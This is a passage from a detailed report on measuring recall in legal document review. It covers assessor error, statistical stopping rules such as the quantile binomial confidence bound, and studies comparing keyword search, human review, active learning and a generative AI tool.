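| Both | 47.6 | 22.6 | 47.5% |

If the judge misses responsive documents in the sample, the recall estimate stays the same on average, though the smaller count widens the confidence interval. Accepting irrelevant documents does much more damage. In a sample of 2,000 documents with 40 responsive ones, a judge who is right about 99% of the non-responsive documents still adds about 20 false ones, and almost all of them count as documents the review missed. At 25% richness, the same judge would add 15 false documents to 500 real ones, and measured recall would fall only from 80% to about 78%.

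One such mistake can matter even more in a stratified sample. In the four-stratum example, a single wrong call in the bottom stratum would lower estimated recall by about three points.

Assessors' errors greatly distorted recall estimates in the 2009 TREC legal experiments. For four topics, the first estimates put the recall of the best teams below 20%, but the final estimates were about 80%. In a 2017 paper, Cormack and Grossman attribute the jump to the sample's design. The sample represented more than 700,000 non-relevant documents, and assessors wrongly accepted sampled documents that represented several thousand of these. A false-positive rate far below 1% would produce that many. Another research team blamed bias among the assessors, but Cormack and Grossman argue that ordinary error rates explain the result equally well.

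Real mistakes are not spread evenly across documents, although the table is based on an even spread. Webber, Chandar and Carterette found that the chance of disagreement about a document depends strongly on where search systems rank it, and that the strength of this relationship varies by topic. If the judge tends to overlook the same difficult documents as the reviewers did, measured recall is too high.

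### Second looks and senior arbiters

In 2009, most of the correction came from a second pass, in which the senior lawyer for the topic decided the documents where a team's result and the first assessor's judgement differed. The same procedure takes little work in a validation sample. In the invented case, a judge who wrongly accepts 1% of the non-responsive documents would disagree with the review on roughly 50 of the 2,000. Rereading those takes an hour, and a second judge with the same low error rate would correct nearly all the wrong acceptances.

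The party has to reread conflicts in both directions, because if it reconsiders only the documents it appears to have missed, every change raises its recall. Teams in the 2008 experiments chose which decisions to appeal, and they appealed 966 of 13,339. The senior lawyers sided with them about 80% of the time, and one team's recall rose by nearly half. The appeals probably corrected real errors, but no team had a reason to appeal a mistake in its own favour. Critics of the 2009 results argued that such appeals had biased the standard towards the participants.

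A second pass also misses any document that the reviewer and the judge both got wrong. Reading every document twice, and a third time where the first two readings differ, would catch more of these errors. This is feasible for a sample of a few thousand documents but would more than double the work on a whole collection.

A less laborious approach uses the software to choose what to reread. In the simulation with Voorhees's assessors, Cormack and Grossman sent a second assessor only the documents for which the reviewer's judgement conflicted with the ranking, such as highly ranked ones that the reviewer had rejected. This took about 750 more readings per topic on average and raised recall from 55% to 64%, with precision almost unchanged at 82%. The second assessor was no more expert than the first, so the gain came from rereading documents that were likely to have been misjudged.

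Two people judging blind can still disagree, and blind judging may also remove useful information. Christman made his third and final judgements blind, on the 901 emails where his first two answers differed. He called it "a challenging review" and tended to choose the negative answer. Cormack and Grossman leave open whether an arbiter should work blind, to reduce bias, or see the earlier reasoning, to help with difficult documents. The Redgrave expert changed some decisions after seeing the generative AI's reasons, which may have corrected mistakes or merely been persuasive.

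A senior arbiter can impose one consistent interpretation, but it may not be the correct one. In the Verizon study, a senior Verizon litigator (Oot, one of the three authors) settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. He sided with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691, so neither team was clearly closer to his view. His decisions brought the combined result closer to the original review, but the overlap was still only 18%. In the Irish case, solicitors who knew the litigation well checked some of the barristers' shared documents. Harbison and colleagues found that the solicitors disagreed with the barristers about as much as the barristers disagreed with each other.

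The senior lawyer's view still has a legal advantage, because an attorney of record must sign the response and answer for it. But that lawyer works for the producing party, and the requesting party may read its own request more broadly. Even under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, the requesting party does not receive the sampled documents that the reviewer marked non-responsive, so it cannot tell how narrowly the reviewer read the request.

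### Comparing methods under the same judge

Disagreement does much less harm to comparisons between two methods. Voorhees ranked the systems in the experiment by their average scores, using many different combinations of the three assessors' judgements. The scores changed with the assessor, but the rankings hardly did. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.938, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. At that level, two rankings put only about 3% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. A strict judge changes every system's score in much the same way, so the better system usually stays ahead.

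A modern replication, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. Eight academics rejudged a popular 2019 test collection, two to each topic. The queries were short and had no explanatory notes, and overlap was only 15%, but the system rankings still had a tau of 0.897. But some systems fell sharply under the new judges, particularly closed large language models and systems trained to imitate them. The researchers suspect that years of development against the same judgements have fitted some systems to the original assessors' preferences.

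The same thing can happen in a lawsuit when the reviewers who train a program also judge its results. That program will look better than one trained by someone else, even if both rank documents equally well. Cormack and Grossman therefore hold that results from such tests are not comparable with results from an independent judge.

Rankings are also less stable when people do much of the work, according to Webber, Chandar and Carterette. Correcting the assessors' errors in the TREC legal experiments changed the teams' relative scores considerably. But *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) found no evidence that conflicting judgements would have changed the official ranking in the 2016 TREC comparison of high-recall methods.

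Most lawsuits allow less comparison than these experiments. Voorhees averaged each system's scores over 48 topics, which evens out differences between assessors, while a case may have a handful of requests and one judge. The producing party has also usually run only one review, so there is no other to compare it with. A recall of 75% in one case cannot fairly be compared with 80% in another, because the judge, the request and the collection all differ. In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that scores from different collections are not comparable, and that people cannot reach the theoretical maximum of 100% recall and 100% precision.

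## When can a review stop with statistical confidence?

Continuous active learning software keeps offering documents until none are left, so the party using it has to decide when to stop reading. Stopping too early leaves recall too low, and stopping too late means paying people to read documents that are nearly all irrelevant. In the invented collection, stopping after 20,000 documents gives 70% recall. Reading on from 50,000 to 100,000 documents raises recall from 90% to 95% and takes another 1,000 hours at 50 documents an hour.

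The party can't look these figures up, because it doesn't know that the collection contains 20,000 responsive documents. It needs a *stopping rule* based on what it can observe. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2021 that continuous reviews had no generally applicable rule with a valid statistical guarantee, and that this had limited their use. They cited the US Department of Justice Antitrust Division's model agreement on machine learning as an example, because it covered only two-phase reviews.

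### Three families of rules

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021), sorts the existing rules into families.

Sample-based rules use a random sample of documents that lawyers have judged. The party estimates recall as the share of the sample's responsive documents that the review has reached. These rules can provide a statistical guarantee, but when richness is low, lawyers must judge many documents to find enough responsive ones.

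Interventional rules change how the software selects documents so that the review itself produces an estimate of how many are responsive. Li and Kanoulas (2020) introduced the main example, AutoStop, in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*. Ordinary continuous active learning gives reviewers the top-ranked documents, whereas AutoStop draws at random from the whole ranking, with higher-ranked documents more likely to be chosen. Because each document's chance of selection is known, the software can weight the responsive ones accordingly, much as in a stratified sample, and estimate the total in the collection.

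Methods that control every selection, such as AutoStop, make reading less efficient. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) simulated reviews of 94 collections, mostly of medical research. If reviewers knew exactly when to stop, they would reach 95% recall after reading an average of 22% of a collection with ordinary continuous active learning and 51% with AutoStop. These methods are also hard to use in practice because users of commercial software usually can't change how it selects documents. Lawyers also often add documents from keyword searches or their own knowledge of the case, which conflicts with controlling every selection.

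Rules of thumb, which Yang and colleagues call heuristic, use only the labels that reviewers produce anyway, so they need no extra reading. A typical rule is to stop after several batches with few responsive documents. These rules work with any software but offer no guarantee.

### Why the first good reading is too optimistic

Suppose a party wants 80% recall. Before the review begins, lawyers judge a random sample of documents and find 30 responsive ones. The party stops the review once it has reached 24 of those 30, because estimated recall is then 80%. Lewis and colleagues describe this rule as widely used and prove that it is biased.

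The average recall at that point is only 77%. The 20,000 responsive documents can be pictured in a line, in the order in which the review would reach them. Two points placed at random on a line divide it, on average, into three equal parts. A review that has reached the first point has therefore covered, on average, only a third of the line, although it has found half of the sample. Thirty points divide the line into 31 parts, so the 24th lies on average 24/31 of the way along, or 77%.

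The bias arises because the party checks the estimate many times and stops the first time it reaches the target. If the sampled documents happen to come early in the review order, the estimate exceeds true recall and the party can stop too soon. If they come late, the estimate is too low, and the party keeps reading until it reaches the target.

The average shortfall is three points, but individual reviews vary much more. This table shows what happens if the party waits to find more of the 30 sampled documents before stopping.

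| Stop on reaching | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 24th of 30 | 77% | 61% |
| 25th | 81% | 43% |
| 26th | 84% | 26% |
| 27th | 87% | 12% |
| 28th | 90% | 4.4% |

Waiting for one more document before stopping corrects the average recall, and Lewis and colleagues propose a rule that does roughly this. But the review would still miss its recall goal 43% of the time.

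In the countdown method, another common approach, the party estimates the total number of responsive documents from a random sample and stops when it has found 80% of that number. This method fails in a different way, because the estimate can be too low or too high. In the invented collection, a party whose sample of 2,000 contained 30 responsive documents instead of 40 would estimate a total of 15,000 and stop after finding 12,000, at 60% recall. With 50 in the sample, it would estimate 25,000 and try to find 20,000, which is every responsive document in the collection.

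### The quantile binomial confidence bound rule

To be confident of reaching the goal, a party has to wait for more of the sampled documents, and the binomial distribution gives the number. Lewis and colleagues call this the *quantile binomial confidence bound* (QBCB) rule:

1. The party chooses a recall goal and a confidence level, here 80% and 95%.
2. It draws a random sample from the whole collection, and lawyers judge it. Here it contains 30 responsive documents. The party keeps these judgements away from both the software and the reviewers.
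3. It calculates how many of the 30 the review must reach, which in this case is 28.
4. It runs the review in any way it likes and stops on reaching the 28th.

The calculation in step 3 uses the same imaginary line. Recall reaches 80% at the 16,000th of the 20,000 responsive documents. The review stops too early if it reaches its 28th sampled document before then, which can happen only if at least 28 of the 30 sampled documents are among the first 16,000.

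Each sampled document has an 80% chance of being among them. The probability that at least 28 are is

P(28) + P(29) + P(30) = 435 × 0.8²⁸ × 0.2² + 30 × 0.8²⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8³⁰

The three terms are about 3.37%, 0.93% and 0.12%, which add up to 4.4%, below the 5% risk that the party accepted. Stopping at the 27th would add P(27), or 7.9%, and raise the risk to 12%, so 28 is the smallest number that works.

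The party may check its progress after every document without weakening the guarantee. The calculation concerns where in the line the 28th document falls, so it already allows for stopping at the first opportunity. The binomial formula assumes the party drew the sample with replacement, and this assumption makes the result slightly conservative for goals above 50%.

Lewis and colleagues consider only one earlier rule of this kind valid, Cormack and Grossman's Target rule. Under it, a party samples documents until it has 10 responsive ones, and stops reviewing once the review has found all 10. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues calculate that the rule guarantees slightly over 74% at that confidence, and that nine documents would be enough for 70%.

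### Why a larger sample allows an earlier stop

With a larger sample, the party can stop after finding a smaller share of it. In the next table, the recall goal is still 80% and the confidence level is still 95%.

| Responsive documents in sample | Documents to sample at 2% richness | Stop on reaching | Average recall when the review stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 700 | 14th | 93% |
| 22 | 1,100 | 21st | 91% |
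| 30 | 1,500 | 28th | 90% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 45th | 88% |
| 129 | 6,450 | 111th | 85% |
| 457 | 22,850 | 380th | 83% |

Fourteen is the minimum. With 13, the review could reach every sampled document and still have a 5.5% chance of falling short.

The guarantee is the same in every row, so the benefit of a larger sample is less unnecessary reading. In the invented collection, going from 80% to 90% recall requires reading another 23,000 documents. Raising the sample from 30 responsive documents to 129 requires 4,950 more readings, but it lowers average recall when the review stops by about five points, which saves more than 10,000 readings. Raising it again to 457 would require another 16,400 readings to save a few thousand, which isn't worthwhile.

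Some sample sizes are poor choices because a slightly larger sample would let the review stop earlier on average. With 22 responsive documents in the sample, the review can stop with one of them unreached, but it needs 30 to leave two. With 29, the review must therefore reach 28 of them, and average recall at the stop rises to 93%. With 30, it still has to reach only 28, and average recall falls to 90%.

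Lewis and colleagues simulated how many documents reviewers would have to read for nine topics in a collection of about 161,000 news articles, drawing 100 random samples of each size. On a difficult topic, where 3% of the articles were relevant, reviewers using the smallest sample had to read 152,324 articles in the worst case, nearly the whole collection. A sample with 129 relevant articles gave the lowest worst-case total. On an easy topic, Algeria, the smallest sample required the least reading. Only 0.24% of the articles were relevant, so larger samples meant reading many more documents. The software had found all the relevant articles within 6,400 documents, so overshooting the recall target could never add much reading.

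### What the guarantee depends on

The rule assumes that the lawyers judged the sample correctly, and accepting irrelevant documents again does the most damage. A lawyer who accepts 1% of the irrelevant documents in a sample of 1,500 adds about 15 false responsive documents to the 30 real ones. The rule then requires the review to reach 41 of the 45, including at least 11 false ones, which the software is unlikely to rank highly. If the false ones are scattered evenly through the ranking, the review will have to read roughly two-thirds of the collection. A second lawyer could prevent this by rereading the 45 documents before the review begins.

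Lewis and colleagues count a document as found once a reviewer has looked at it, so their recall guarantee does not cover responsive documents that first-pass reviewers read and reject. The party could instead count only the sampled documents that reviewers accept, but if they rejected a third, it would count only about 20 of the 30 and never reach the 28th.

The guarantee covers only the collection from which the party drew the sample. In litigation, new documents often arrive after the review has started, and Lewis and colleagues leave both this problem and disagreement among assessors to future work. A party that abandons a slow sample and draws a new one also loses the guarantee, because it has given itself a second chance to stop early by luck.

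### Testing the discard set more than once

Many parties use a mixed procedure instead. They read until few responsive documents turn up, then run an elusion test on a sample of the unread documents. If the test fails, they use the sample to train the software, continue the review and test again later.

Suppose a party accepts the review if a sample of 300 unread documents contains no responsive ones. When 1% of the unread documents are responsive, a single test has about a 5% chance of passing. If the party reads more documents between tests but that share barely changes, the chance of passing at least one of five tests is about 22%.

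*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out when such tests are valid. The party must fix its selection and its testing procedure before anyone sees the labels. If a test fails, the party can use the labels from that test to improve the search, but not to certify the improved version. Certification requires fresh labels and, for an overall guarantee, a plan made in advance for dividing the permitted risk of error among the tests.

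They also describe a way to test several cut-offs without this penalty, which suits collections that software has already ranked. The party fixes the cut-offs and the largest acceptable number of missed documents in advance. It first tests the cut-off that selects the most documents, then moves to cut-offs that select fewer until a test fails, and uses the last cut-off that passed.

For example, a party might consider selecting 100,000, 50,000 or 27,000 documents from the invented collection and be willing to miss up to 3,000 relevant ones. The first two selections miss 1,000 and 2,000, and the third misses 4,000. The party would choose an inadequate cut-off only if the test at 27,000 passed by mistake, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. If it instead started with the smallest selection and worked upwards until one passed, each inadequate cut-off it tested would add another chance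 of passing by mistake.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that labels from the selected documents alone can't put any useful limit on the number of responsive documents missed. Those labels would be the same even if every unselected document were responsive, so no calculation based on them could rule that out.

They then calculate how much sampling a guarantee requires. Suppose a party discards 900,000 documents and wants to show that fewer than 1,000 of them are responsive. It accepts a 5% risk of being wrong, and wants at least a 95% chance of passing if it has missed nothing. Any valid method must sample at least 810 discarded documents on average, however it chooses them. A simple random sample of about 2,700 is enough if none of those documents is responsive. These results assume that every label is correct.

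### Rules of thumb

A rule of thumb therefore depends on an assumption about the documents nobody has read, usually that the software has ranked them sensibly. Three of the rules that Yang and colleagues tested show how different the results can be:

- The low-yield rule stops the review when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer responsive documents. Cautious teams wait for several such batches. The Irish barristers' rule of three batches below 5% was of this type.
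- The 2,399 rule stops it after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of responsive documents found. The number 2,399 comes from the sample size for estimating elusion within two percentage points.
- The knee rule looks for the bend in the gain curve. It stops the review when the slope before the bend is at least six times the slope after it, as long as the review has found at least 150 responsive documents. With fewer, the slope ratio has to be higher.

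If the invented collection's gain curve ran straight between the points in the earlier table, the 2,399 rule would stop the review after about 15,000 documents, at 52% recall. The low-yield rule would stop it after about 27,000, at 80% recall, and the knee rule after about 55,000, at just over 90%. None of the three rules uses the party's recall goal.

Yang and colleagues compared these rules with two of their own, Quant and QuantCI, which estimate recall from the software's scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum over any set of documents is the expected number of responsive documents in that set. Quant divides the sum for the documents already read by the sum for the whole collection. QuantCI also calculates a confidence interval and stops the review only when the interval's lower end reaches the recall goal.

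They ran 450 simulated reviews on 45 news topics. The table gives their results for a goal of 70% recall, with the mean squared errors converted to percentage points. Cost includes the extra reading needed to reach the goal if the rule stopped the review too early.

| Rule | Typical distance from 70% recall | Cost compared with a perfect stop |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | 18 points | 2.4 times |
| QuantCI | 21 points | 2.4 times |
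| 2,399 | 26 points | 3.8 times |
| Low yield, waiting three more batches | 35 points | 5.2 times |
| Low yield, first such batch | 50 points | 13.7 times |

The low-yield rule did worst because it doesn't account for the size of the task. On a topic with few relevant articles, even a good batch may contain fewer than 20 of them. The knee rule did well at 70%, the goal it was designed for, but a typical miss of 18 points is far too large for a party that has promised a minimum.

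Random samples were much more accurate than the rules of thumb. In a closer look at one topic where 0.2% of articles were relevant, sample-based stopping came within one batch of the ideal point for every recall goal except 90%. But getting 20 relevant articles in a random sample required reading about 9,400 articles, so the total amount of reading was usually higher than with the rules of thumb. For the 90% goal, it was similar or lower.

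### Estimating the total from repeat sightings

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by counting how many animals they have seen once and how many twice. If they have seen most only once, they have probably missed many others. Bron and colleagues apply this idea to documents, using an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987.

Their system has five members that search the collection separately. Four use different machine-learning methods, and the fifth picks documents at random. When a member proposes a document that a reviewer has already judged, the system passes on the existing label without asking again. It then counts how many members have found each relevant document. If f₁ documents have one finder and f₂ have two, the estimated number that nobody has found is

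f₀ = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In one test, the collection had 2,481 research abstracts, 120 of them relevant. After 500 decisions, reviewers had found 92 relevant abstracts, 40 of them through only one member and 33 through two. The estimated number still missing was 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, for an estimated total of 116. Estimated recall was therefore 92/116, or 79%, and true recall was 92/120, or 77%.

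The 95% confidence interval for the total number of relevant documents ran from 103 to 145. A cautious version of the rule estimates recall using the upper end, which gives only 63%, and stops the review when this estimate reaches the goal.

When some documents are harder to find than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the total number of relevant documents, so it tends to overstate recall. In a lawsuit, the hard ones might be the emails that call the valve "weeping". All four learning programs work from the words in documents, so they could easily miss the same ones, though the random searcher might find a few.

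Bron and colleagues compared the cautious version with other rules, using 2,820 simulated reviews per rule. The table shows the results for a goal of 95% recall. The Target rule and the rules of thumb can't be set to a recall goal, so for them the last column shows how often they happened to reach 95%.

| Rule | Share of collection read | Average recall | Reviews that reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
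| Budget (a relative of the knee rule) | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| Target (all 10 sampled documents) | 38% | 92% | 48% |
| Chao, cautious version | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| 2,399 | 68% | 99% | 95% |
| AutoStop, cautious version | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| Knee | 82% | 99% | 93% |

Chao's estimator performed well on average but missed the goal in 30% of reviews, despite its 95% interval. The system checked the estimate after every ten decisions and stopped the first time it met the goal, which probably raised the failure rate. The Target rule reached 70% recall in 97% of reviews, in line with its 95% guarantee.

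Some rules of thumb beat Chao's estimator in these tests, but they may not do so in a lawsuit. A typical test collection had only 3,000 to 5,000 documents, so a rule that waits for 200 irrelevant documents in a row checks a substantial share of the collection before stopping. In a collection of a million, 200 documents would be a tiny share. The knee rule, which was among the rules that needed the least review on the news topics, stopped only a third of these reviews before they ran out of documents, because many collections had fewer than 100 relevant ones. With a 95% goal, QuantCI never stopped a review early.

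Callaghan and Müller-Hansen devised a very cautious alternative, in which the party stops only when a statistical test rejects the possibility that recall is below the goal. One version switches to random sampling near the end to make the test valid. It reached 95% recall in every review, but reviewers had to read 82% of the documents. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for choosing studies for medical reviews. Its users can stop either after a run of irrelevant records or when this type of test succeeds.

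### Recent work

Much recent research tries to predict the stopping point more accurately. Stevenson (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, models the rate at which relevant documents appear as reviewers move down the ranking. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trains a program by trial and error to decide when to stop, and one trained model can serve several recall goals. Both methods did well on test collections that include legal documents. Stevenson's reached the desired recall without excessive reading "in the majority of cases", which helps in planning a review but is not a guarantee a lawyer could give an opponent.

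Other researchers question whether recall should decide when to stop. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises rules like the quantile binomial confidence bound because they certify recall without regard to the cost of reaching it. It proposes stopping according to the value of the decision the documents will inform. In a lawsuit, how to weigh that cost is a question of proportionality.

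*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested a similar idea on 135 medical questions, such as whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases. Their better rule stops the review once the confidence interval around the estimate excludes the threshold. On the 75% question, it gave the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time. Reviewers read about a quarter of the documents and found 42% of the relevant ones.

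This approach doesn't transfer easily to discovery, where parties still work to recall targets, as Fletcher and Stevenson note. Medical reviewers who stop early are deciding how much evidence they need for their own question, whereas a producing party would be deciding for its opponent and would have an incentive to settle for less.

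## How complete are keyword search, human review, machine learning and generative AI in practice?

Researchers have measured all four methods on real business documents, and each method's results vary widely. In one 2009 experiment, human reviewers working on different requests found from 25% to 80% of the responsive documents. Because recall also depends on the request and on who judges which documents are responsive, the most informative studies run two methods on the same documents and score both against the same set of judgments.

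### Keyword search: a test from 1985

The classic test of keyword search, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), used just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The search program, IBM's STAIRS, let users combine words with AND and OR, or require them to appear in the same sentence or paragraph.

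The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the program turned these into queries, sent the lawyers the results, and revised the queries as often as the lawyers wanted. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search ended only when the lawyer who requested it stated in writing that it had reached that level.

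Blair and Maron then measured 40 of the searches and used the other 11 to check their procedure. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. The worst search found 2.8% of the relevant documents and the best 78.7%, and four out of five searches found 20% or less. These recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents and did not count any elsewhere. They sampled this way because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests.

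The result astonished the lawyers. About four in five documents in the sets they had been reading were relevant, but that proportion doesn't show how many relevant documents are missing.

Many searches failed because nobody could predict the words people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" with the relevant names. Critics of the company had called it an accident, but people who might be to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". One piece of equipment went by five names, and the researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing them, stopping only because they ran out of time.

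The size of the collection made this worse. A single common term could return more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added terms until the results were few enough to read. Each term added with AND can exclude relevant documents. Suppose a query joins five terms this way, the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each one, and each has a 70% chance of appearing in a relevant document. If these chances are independent, the probability that the query finds a given relevant document is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

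When a lawyer personally redid five of the searches, average recall was 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study covers one case. Its searchers were preparing a defence, so they wanted useful documents and had no duty to produce every responsive one. They also had to keep each set of results small. A party that now uses keywords only as a first filter can search with broader terms, but it still has to guess which words the relevant documents contain.

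### Software against people: the 2009 experiments

In 2009 it was still unclear whether software-assisted review could match lawyers who read every document. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, examined this using data from that year's legal experiments at the Text REtrieval Conference. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from the failed energy company Enron. The organisers supplied a mock complaint and seven requests for documents, and assigned a senior lawyer to each request to decide which documents were responsive.

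The article concerns five of the requests. The company H5 handled one by writing many narrow queries and refining them repeatedly, and its staff read 20,000 documents in the process. A University of Waterloo team handled the other four. Its members searched by hand, then used a form of active learning first built to filter spam, and produced only documents that one of them had looked at. On average, the teams read 1.9% of the collection for each request.

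The organisers had recruited first-pass assessors to judge a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used those judgments to estimate how the same people would have scored if they had reviewed the whole collection. Law students judged two of the five requests, and lawyers employed by document-review companies judged the other three.

| Request | Manual reviewers | Software-assisted recall | Manual recall | Software-assisted precision | Manual precision |
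|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| 202 (certain financial transactions) | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| 203 | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| 204 (destroying documents) | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| 207 (football and gambling) | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| **Average** | | **76.7%** | **59.3%** | **84.7%** | **31.7%** |

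The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the 17-point difference in recall is not statistically significant. The recall difference comes almost entirely from requests 203 and 204. Manual review had higher recall on requests 202 and 207, though only slightly on one of them. The article therefore shows that software-assisted review can find about as much as manual review while selecting far fewer irrelevant documents, but it does not establish whether software-assisted review usually finds more.

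The student reviewers' very low precision does not mean that they judged documents at random. Waterloo's figures for request 201 imply that the collection held about 2,500 responsive documents. To reach 75.6% recall with 5% precision, the reviewers would have had to select about 38,000 documents. About 36,000 of those would have been wrong, which is only about 4% of the irrelevant documents in the collection.

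H5's result also complicates the lesson of the 1985 study, because its method relied on queries yet reached 76% recall with 84% precision. It did so by spending seven to eight weeks on one request, repeatedly measuring recall and precision and rewriting the queries until the results were good enough. Two lawyers who simply agree on a list of search terms do no comparable work. H5 declined to say how many hours its process took.

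There are several objections to the comparison. Cormack's university ran four of the five software-assisted reviews, using the method he had developed, and both he and Grossman helped coordinate the legal experiments. The manual scores are projections from samples with an unusually high share of responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack expect that people would have done worse on the whole collection, since reviewers tend to miss more responsive documents when they rarely see one, but nobody tested this. Enron's story was also so well known that it may have influenced everyone involved.

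Appeals to the senior lawyer helped the teams by letting them overturn first-pass decisions. But where nobody appealed, the first-pass assessor's decision counted as correct, which helped the manual reviewers' scores. The manual reviewers also had detailed written guidelines that the teams lacked.

For two requests, Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that a professional reviewer had rejected but the software-assisted team and the senior lawyer had accepted. They classed 65% as plain errors, 31% as misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% as open to argument. In one plain error, a reviewer working on the request about destroying documents rejected an email whose writer promised to be "shredding 'till 11am". These figures are open to the objection that teams appealed only against obvious mistakes.

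Ordinary users of machine learning may not do as well as these teams. When barristers in the Irish insurance litigation used a commercial active learning tool, recall estimated from blind samples ranged from 24% to 69%, depending on the category. Those figures include the documents that the barristers read and rejected.

### Generative AI against managed review: the 2026 opioid study

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a working paper by Robert Keeling and three colleagues comparing Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review, with a conventional *managed review*, in which a vendor supplies and supervises a team of contract reviewers. The managed review used Relativity's active learning software. Both reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from the files of the drug company Mallinckrodt, which the University of California, San Francisco, holds in a public archive of opioid-industry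 documents.

The standard for responsiveness was deliberately difficult. A document had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded the federal rules on marketing drugs, including the rules on controlled substances, so a document that only discussed selling opioids did not qualify.

Robinson (2026), in *Waterloo and Elevate researchers say Redgrave's aiR study compared two different tasks*, describes how the two reviews worked. Ray Mangum, one of the Redgrave authors, wrote 43 successive versions of the prompt in about 18 hours, and then ran the tool once over the whole collection. The managed review had 24 people from the vendor Cimplifi. They read 34,409 documents in the order the software chose, which took about 1,123 hours, and later read the 10,595 documents that the software had ranked below its cut-off. (Robinson edits the news site ComplexDiscovery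 and is also chief marketing officer of a company that sells document review.)

Kevin Reiss, another Redgrave author, then acted as the expert. He judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's answers and found 73 responsive. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals. The number of documents selected follows from the recall and precision.

| | Generative AI review | Managed review |
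|---|---|---|
| Found, of the expert's 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Selected, of the 1,000 sampled | about 224 | about 120 |
| Reported working time | 18 lawyer hours | 1,123 reviewer hours |

The intervals for recall do not overlap, so sampling chance is a poor explanation for the gap. The generative AI tool also selected nearly twice as many documents as the managed review. In the sample, it selected about 104 more documents and found 17 more responsive ones, so about 16% of the net addition was responsive. In the full collection, that would mean roughly 4,700 extra documents, about 770 of them responsive. Many requesting parties in a serious case would gladly accept the extra documents to get the responsive ones, especially if the other side's reviewers removed the irrelevant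 ones first.

Several businesses had an interest in the result. Relativity sells aiR and promotes the study as independent in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Keeling advises clients on discovery, and according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, his team creates and tests generative AI tools, sometimes with vendors. Cimplifi lost the comparison but also sells review that uses AI. Its *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) endorses the findings and reports that the contract reviewers did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual.

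### What the managed review's own check reported

Before the expert's sample, the managed review had estimated its recall at 100% by the usual method of sampling the documents it had set aside. The software had placed 71 of the expert's 73 documents above its cut-off, so nearly all the losses came from the contract reviewers' errors, which this method cannot detect.

Neil Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider with a forthcoming academic article on validating AI-assisted review, regards this as the finding to remember from the study. He points out in *Gen AI TAR* that a lawyer who correctly followed an accepted method would have certified a review as nearly perfect when it had missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

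### The ten decisions the expert reversed

After the blind review, Redgrave went back to 151 documents that the expert had marked non-responsive and the AI had marked responsive. This time the expert could read the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of the 151 to responsive and moved six more to borderline.

In *Results Are In*, a guest post on Relativity's blog, Keeling takes this as evidence that the tool can help an expert find documents he missed. Cameron argues that either the ten corrections were right, and the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents (12%) in his blind review, or they were wrong, and fluent reasoning had persuaded him to accept irrelevant documents. No second expert judged the ten, so the study doesn't show which happened.

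The expert also took a second look only at documents that the AI had selected and he had rejected, so every reversed decision had to favour the AI. Counting the ten reversed decisions as responsive raises the AI's recall slightly, to 74 out of 83, or 89%, and its precision to 33%. The managed review's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had selected. Redgrave did not rely on these changes for its main result, and Cameron notes that it counted close calls against the AI. He suggests a better experiment, in which the expert reviews both kinds of disagreement and an independent expert then decides who was right.

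### The same data with the same last step

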